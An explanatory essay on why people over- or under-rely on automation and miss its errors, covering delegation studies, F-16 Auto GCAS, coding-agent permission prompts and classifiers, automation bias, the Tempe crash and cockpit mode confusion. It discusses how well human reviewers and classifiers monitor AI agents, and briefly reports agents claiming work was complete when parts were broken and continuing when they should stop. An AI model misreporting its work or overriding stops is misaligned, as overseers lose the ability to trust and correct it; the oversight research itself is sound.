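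Someone can trust a machine as much as it deserves and still choose badly if they overestimate their own ability. Suppose an operator knows that the automatic controller is right 90% of the time. If the operator is right 80% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time, they will take manual control and do worse. Teaching them about the machine's accuracy won't change that choice, because they already know it.

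Biswas and colleagues found both influences in their 2026 experiment, where participants chose on each trial whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. With self-confidence held constant, estimating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%. With that estimate held constant, 10 points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. The effect of self-confidence was less consistent when the researchers didn't account for beliefs about the AI.

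The comparison may work differently when the partner is a person. Lee and See describe a pasteurization experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which some participants could hand a pump to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another operator. The same software ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to hand over when participants knew the partner was a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they use a machine.

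### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm or a target detector, must be to help. They collected 35 results from 20 studies and plotted the gain or loss from using an aid against the aid's reliability. The fitted line crossed zero at a reliability of about 0.70, so on average people did worse with a less reliable aid than with none. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which suggests they relied on the aid to free attention for other tasks.

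*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold at about 0.75 and adds that people may keep relying on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone.

A simple model gives the same pattern. If a person is right a share h of the time, an aid is right a share r of the time, and the person follows the aid in a share w of cases without regard to which cases it gets right, then together they are right in

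h + w(r − h)

of cases. The aid helps only if r is greater than h. An aid that is right 70% of the time lifts a person who is right 60% of the time and drags down one who is right 80% of the time. On this model the threshold is the person's own accuracy, so 0.70 summarizes the tasks and people in those 20 studies and is no constant to design by. The model leaves out the attention that an aid frees for other work, which can make even a mediocre aid worth having.

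The model also assumes that people can't tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice. An ideal user would weigh the advice and never do worse with it than without it. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well an observer separates signals from noise. An unbiased observer who is right 75% of the time has a d′ of 1.35. If two observers make independent errors, their combined d′ can in principle reach √(a² + b²), where a and b are their separate values. Two observers who are each right 75% of the time could therefore reach about 83% together, so an aid whose accuracy is at the supposed threshold should help a good deal.

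In practice people gain much less. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3 (about 93% correct) and displayed a level of certainty with each judgment. They performed almost as poorly as the least efficient models of how to combine two judgments, and combined the information less efficiently than pairs of people did. The result points to disuse of aids well above the threshold. Together with the earlier studies, it suggests that people rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones, as they would if their trust had low resolution.

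A single reliability figure also does not show how often the event occurs. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of real faults and stays silent in 90% of normal cases, but only one case in a hundred is a fault. Then eleven of every twelve alarms will be false. Lee and See cite evidence that false alarms slow people's responses to warnings, and that this effect weakened when people heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were.

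### The F-16 system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, requires an unusual degree of trust because it takes control without first getting the pilot's approval. The U.S. Air Force began fielding it on F-16 fighters in 2014, after decades of development with NASA and Lockheed Martin. Fighter pilots fly into the ground when they lose track of their height or attitude, or when a hard turn drains blood from the brain and they pass out, in which case a warning can't help them.

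The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point where it can still escape, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then gives control back to the pilot. The pilot keeps authority because they can override the system, but they can't do this if they have passed out.

The designers followed three rules in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense for a system that takes control, because pilots will want it switched off if it interferes during a low-level attack, and it can't prevent crashes when it's off. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Someone flying low on purpose rarely triggers it, and when it does act, the pilot has very probably lost control of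 the situation. In the terms of Horvitz's rule, the designers set a very high threshold for acting, which they could do because the escape maneuver is quick enough to work even after the wait.

By 2019 the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS began the recovery while the student was still unconscious. The count is not a controlled comparison, because each save depends on a judgment about what would otherwise have happened, but in cases like this one there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash.

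In a 2016 case study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, an escape maneuver like the one a pilot would choose, and training that let them see and verify the system's reliability. These factors fit Lee and See's bases for trust well, since the pilots had evidence of both performance and process. The group also surveyed 142 operational pilots and interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service. Pilots generally trusted it, and stories of confirmed saves strengthened that trust. Few pilots ever need a save, so most of what they know about how the system performs in an emergency must come from tests and colleagues.

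### How trust in a coding agent changes with use

Coding agents give their users far more direct experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

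Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic attributes the difference to how people supervise: new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but notes that it may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

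Anthropic's employees relied more on Claude Code as its results improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas nearly all turns in Claude Code lasted under an hour. This comparison is weak because METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. METR's figure is also for a success rate of 50%, which does little to justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

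A second dataset, of about a million tool calls by customers' own agents, covers more kinds of work but shows only isolated actions. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. About 80% of calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

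The data have serious limits. They cover one company's models over a few months, and the Claude Code figures come almost entirely from software work, where people can test the result by running it. Claude classified the tasks and often recorded human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper bounds. The default settings push new users toward approving each step, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more interruption. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay, so individuals may have changed less than the rise in automatic approval suggests.

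The study's main limitation is that it counts how often people stepped in, but not how many errors they let through. It therefore supports Anthropic's view that experienced users still supervise, but can't show that they do it well enough. Anthropic also argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That seems right, given how often people skip the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. In the new default, a classifier screens the agent's commands. Anthropic says its own and outside tests suggest that this is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts.

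### What developers want before they grant more autonomy

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers who use coding agents what would make them give the agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into categories, which could overlap. Of these answers, 66% asked for reliable agents, 35% for agents that show what they do and why, 34% for agents bounded by permissions and other limits, and 19% for agents whose actions can be reversed. At least one of visibility, limits or reversibility appeared in 59% of answers.

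These answers are sensible, but many of the same developers don't act as if the conditions mattered. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading secret files, without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to review approval requests less closely and were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did.

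Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

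Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possibility is that careful people both inspect diffs and scrutinize risky requests.

Some of the unreviewed approvals may be reasonable, because a familiar command in an isolated test environment needs little thought. Developers may also watch the agent work instead of studying its requests, as 57% said they did. They stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). The survey relies on self-reports from one point in time, so it can't separate these explanations.

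### Four conditions that can be tested

Before relying on a machine, people should check that someone knows how reliable it is on this kind of task, that its errors are visible, that any damage it does can be reversed, and that it has a working fallback. These conditions restate what developers ask for and what the F-16 pilots got.

Reliability has to be measured on the task in question. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that compares a running estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. After running it, they faulted their own design for starting the trustworthiness estimate from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task.

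An average success rate isn't enough either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, they run every task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, and a user can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with an even chance of success on every task scores 0, although it has the same average success rate.

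Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, much less than accuracy. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved, and some were still sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". These results come from two benchmarks with one software setup each, so they may not carry over to other work.

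*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three sources of such variation: chance in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in how the agent plans. Users can clarify their instructions, but variation from the other two sources has to be measured over many runs. If an agent completes 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that no one can lower them afterward, and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score.

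A person can catch an error if the machine flags it or if the error is easy to find. An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help the user find errors. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which fifth to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

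The person may not find the errors unaided. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often saw agents report that work was complete when parts were missing or broken. An organization can plant known errors in an agent's work and measure how many people catch. That rate must at least exceed the minimum at which asking a person is worthwhile.

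Reversibility is easier to check, because someone can delete a copy of the data and try to restore it. At a rate of 0.8% irreversible actions, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would take about four actions that nobody can undo. These irreversible actions need separate treatment. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have a good average.

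How reliable a machine must be depends on the other conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. The F-16's recovery maneuver can't be undone and leaves the pilot no time to review it, so the designers had to make false activations extremely rare.

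A fallback needs its own test, in which the person deliberately fails to respond. The financial services profile lists two suitable measures, recovery success and time to safety. Rabanser and colleagues come close to such a test by making tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most models performed almost as well as under normal conditions. But they measured whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that always finds another way to finish could score well and still be dangerous when it should stop. The tester should also withhold an approval or cut off access to the user, then record whether the agent stops, what state it leaves the work in, and how long it takes to reach that state.

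## Why do people miss the errors of a machine they supervise?

Asking a person to approve a machine's actions helps only if the person notices when an action is wrong, and people often don't. Human-factors researchers distinguish four causes: declining vigilance, complacency after repeated success, automation bias, and the loss of situation awareness that comes from watching instead of acting.

Suppose a developer approves a command that deletes the wrong folder. If they have been reading prompts for two hours and can no longer concentrate, their vigilance has declined. If they didn't read this prompt because the last 200 were fine, they were complacent. If they read the command but accepted the agent's comment that nothing used the folder, without looking inside, they showed automation bias. If they no longer know what the folder contains because the agent reorganized the project an hour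 ago, they have lost situation awareness and may miss the problem even when they study the command closely.

### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, even when there is no machine to trust. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task modeled on watching a radar screen. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a machine can be similar. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) point out that automation gives operators less to do but often too much to monitor.

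Complacency depends on the machine's past performance. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People had little trouble when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that the failures were easy to see and that participants missed them because they were attending to other tasks.

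Some complacency is reasonable, because checking every action of a very reliable machine wastes time. But as a machine improves, its supervisors can become complacent and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. They may still miss fewer errors overall. If a machine's errors fall from 100 to 10 in every 10,000 actions while the detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, the number of missed errors drops from 20 to 8. The danger is greatest when the few remaining errors are the serious ones.

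Some people keep relying on a machine after it starts failing. A MITRE review of complacency research describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could let an automated system sort letters from numbers while they kept a marker on target. Students used the system no less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third used it throughout the failure, but the result doesn't show whether they missed the failure or noticed it and kept using the system anyway.

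Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It can occur on the first use, before the machine has a track record. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. The NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* notes that organizations introduce decision aids to reduce human error. But in 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with none. They made both kinds of error even though they had other instruments in view that were always correct.

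Kaber and Endsley describe a fatal error of omission. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit tried to take off without setting the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and only one person on board survived. A warning system should have alerted the crew, but it failed, and they had not checked the settings themselves.

### Watching instead of acting

Even an alert, suitably skeptical person may not understand what is happening, because a machine has been doing the work. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot's corrections hid the growing imbalance from the captain. When those corrections stopped, the jet rolled over and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

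The classic experiment on this problem is Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and kept more or less control depending on the condition. Then the system failed and they had to decide without it. People who had been working with automation took longer to decide, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness. Awareness fell less when people had kept more control.

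The loss was mainly in understanding. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which draws on the 1995 experiment, people who only monitor a system can still perceive basic facts about it, but they understand less of how the situation is changing. The developer, for example, would see that a folder had moved but not realize that another program depended on its old location.

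Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including vigilance and complacency, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was most likely responsible. Slides on the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's site connect this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better. One limit of the experiment is that it measured how well people recovered after the system stopped helping, a failure that is easier to notice than a system that keeps working and gives wrong answers.

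Later work showed that automation doesn't always reduce situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 students clear colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center, at ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation handed control back for a minute at random moments. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when they and the computer worked out strategies together. They recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves, but their situation awareness was higher when the computer did the choosing. Handing over part of a job can therefore free attention for understanding the rest.

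### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage of the task, or if it also took on later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. This measure takes every pair of conditions, counts the pairs in which more automation went with a higher score, subtracts those in which it went with a lower score, and divides by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1 to +1. The averages were as follows:

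| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery.

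The −0.90 is not very solid. The individual results suggest it comes from only two of the six experiments, both by members of the group that wrote the meta-analysis. One of them is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). The finding on situation awareness is also partly indirect, because the group counted missing a machine's error or following its bad advice as evidence of low awareness. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students.

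Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as the effect predicts. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks can't predict how people will perform in a control room.

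Four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). They object that the simulated failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself makes a mistake. They also object to the measure of awareness, which relied on crews' judgments of how important various readings were. A crew could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In their own ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

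The first objection is the strongest, and it also applies to AI agents. An agent that helps a developer find a bug in old code is like the procedure system, and more help may well improve the result. If the agent introduces the bug, the developer has to catch the agent's own mistake, which the nuclear experiment didn't test. But Wickens and colleagues don't show that the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms, and they accept that the question is open. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) also describe earlier findings on drivers' workload and on how often they look away from the road as mixed.

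### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people catch dangerous permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

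Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier in auto mode, Claude Code's new default. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

Even the early rate is below the 22% minimum from the worked example on when a machine should ask, and a rate of 5% would justify very few interruptions.

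The decline fits a loss of vigilance, complacency or both, and the experiment can't separate them. It also compares different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 before the planted one appeared, in which case part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

A person also added very little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, leaving 110 that both missed. Blocking a command whenever either one objected would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

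This comparison calls for caution, partly because Anthropic was justifying a product change. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to refuse than a developer with a real database. If they knew they were in a study, they may also have assumed that nothing in it could do damage. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% means little without the share of safe commands that it wrongly blocked, which Anthropic doesn't report for this experiment.

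Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

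The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That seems sounder for the worst actions, because it doesn't depend on anyone or anything spotting them.

### What an approval rate can't show

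Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking without reading. The experiment supports this, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it. If 5 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those five would approve 99.5%, more than the actual users do.

People also refuse safe requests, perhaps because they want the work done differently. If π is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the share of safe requests refused, then

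approval rate = 1 − πd − (1 − π)f

With π at 0.005, going from catching nothing to catching everything changes the approval rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the variation comes from f:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 5) | Safe requests refused (of 995) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches every danger, fussy about style | 5 | 25 | 97.0% |
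| Misses every danger, fussier about style | 0 | 30 | 97.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every danger and the other none. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, and these figures have the same problem. People may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often.

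Planting known errors is better because it measures d directly. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. The method needs a reasonable number of trials. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is about 2 percentage points, but a team that plants 20 errors and catches 10 can only place its true rate between roughly 30% and 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A team that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many subtle ones it catches, and reviewers who find planted errors every day may become more alert.

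### Careful checks that miss the defect

The testers who approved a dangerous command may have barely read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a smaller experiment on people who did check. The 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail on another, and had a silent defect that passed the tests on the third. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

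Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Few had simply stopped paying attention. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

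| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

One more participant in each round fixed the defect without going through these stages. Most failures happened because the participant's checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

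This looks more like automation bias than fatigue. Participants gave passing tests, a machine's signal that the work is fine, more weight than the instructions justified. Professionals sometimes do the same. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly at Microsoft, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

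More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time went into the repair.

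Participants ran extra checks about as often in the second round as in the first, so the improvement came from better checks. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant said this had made them suspect a trap. The group had also had more practice, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A single success may therefore be enough to restore complacency, though Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The 11 cases come from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The experiment also used short tasks with planted defects, so its percentages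 describe how people check and can't be used to predict how many errors they would miss in a large project.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat whose job was to supervise it and take control if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

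The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to keep the car from braking for false alarms, so the operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving.

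The operator was therefore the only effective safeguard and had to notice the error without help from the machine. The board found that the operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency, poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

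Phones distract drivers in ordinary cars too, but there a driver who looks away for long soon drifts out of the lane, which is a reminder to watch the road. A self-driving car stays in its lane, so the driver gets no such reminder. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that high automation lets drivers turn to other tasks, and that their situation awareness deteriorates when they do.

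Uber had made such lapses more likely. Months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely watched the recordings from the camera that filmed operators. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also kept the factory-fitted braking system on during tests, so the car could brake even if both people missed the danger.

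## What must an operator see of a machine's state to catch its errors?

The operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, but people also miss errors while looking at the instruments. They may see every reading and still not know why the machine is acting as it is or what it will do next. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, because airliners since the 1980s have carried computers that can fly most of a route.

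### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. A target of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

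A mode error is an action that would be right in a different mode. Mode confusion is broader, and includes knowing the name of the mode but not what the machine will do in it. A word processor changes modes only when its user does something, but an automated aircraft can also change modes by itself, for example when it reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves a safe range. Pilots can therefore lose track of the mode even when they did nothing to change it.

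Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system, a computer that followed a programmed route and gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots and got 135 replies. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents described in the replies are more useful than the percentages.

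In one incident, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent would begin, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots, even though the autopilot, automatic throttles and descent mode were all on. The crew then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path. Although the crew could see their altitude, speed and active modes, they could not easily see that the old cruising altitude in the computer was keeping the aircraft from descending.

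Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not ordered. For instance, if a pilot selected too steep a climb, the system switched to a different climb mode to protect the aircraft's speed, and the rate of climb changed sharply.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six had nearly finished training. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route.

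The 20 pilots did much worse when asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles keep driving the engines toward takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the system, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it at once did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. Some of the sixteen could describe how the throttles worked but had not applied that knowledge, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

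Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods didn't time the delays precisely, but delays that long suggest that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a fault.

Pilots also had trouble predicting what the aircraft would do next. Only five of the 20 could predict the two main mode indications during takeoff. To make such predictions, a pilot has to combine the active modes on one display, the route on another and the target values on a control panel, and understand how the modes interact.

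Better training might help, since experience reduced simple slips. The six pilots in training made nine slips in which they entered new targets without switching on the mode that would use them, while the 14 experienced pilots made two. But experienced pilots also struggled in rare situations. Sarter and Woods argue that experience alone can't easily fix this when displays are poor, because pilots learn little if they can't see why the aircraft did something surprising. The scenario was built to expose known weak points, and some of the questions were hypothetical, so the results don't show how often pilots make such mistakes in normal flying.

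Mode confusion contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous setting. Selecting it then also switched the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't expect a mode change and so didn't check for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

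### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

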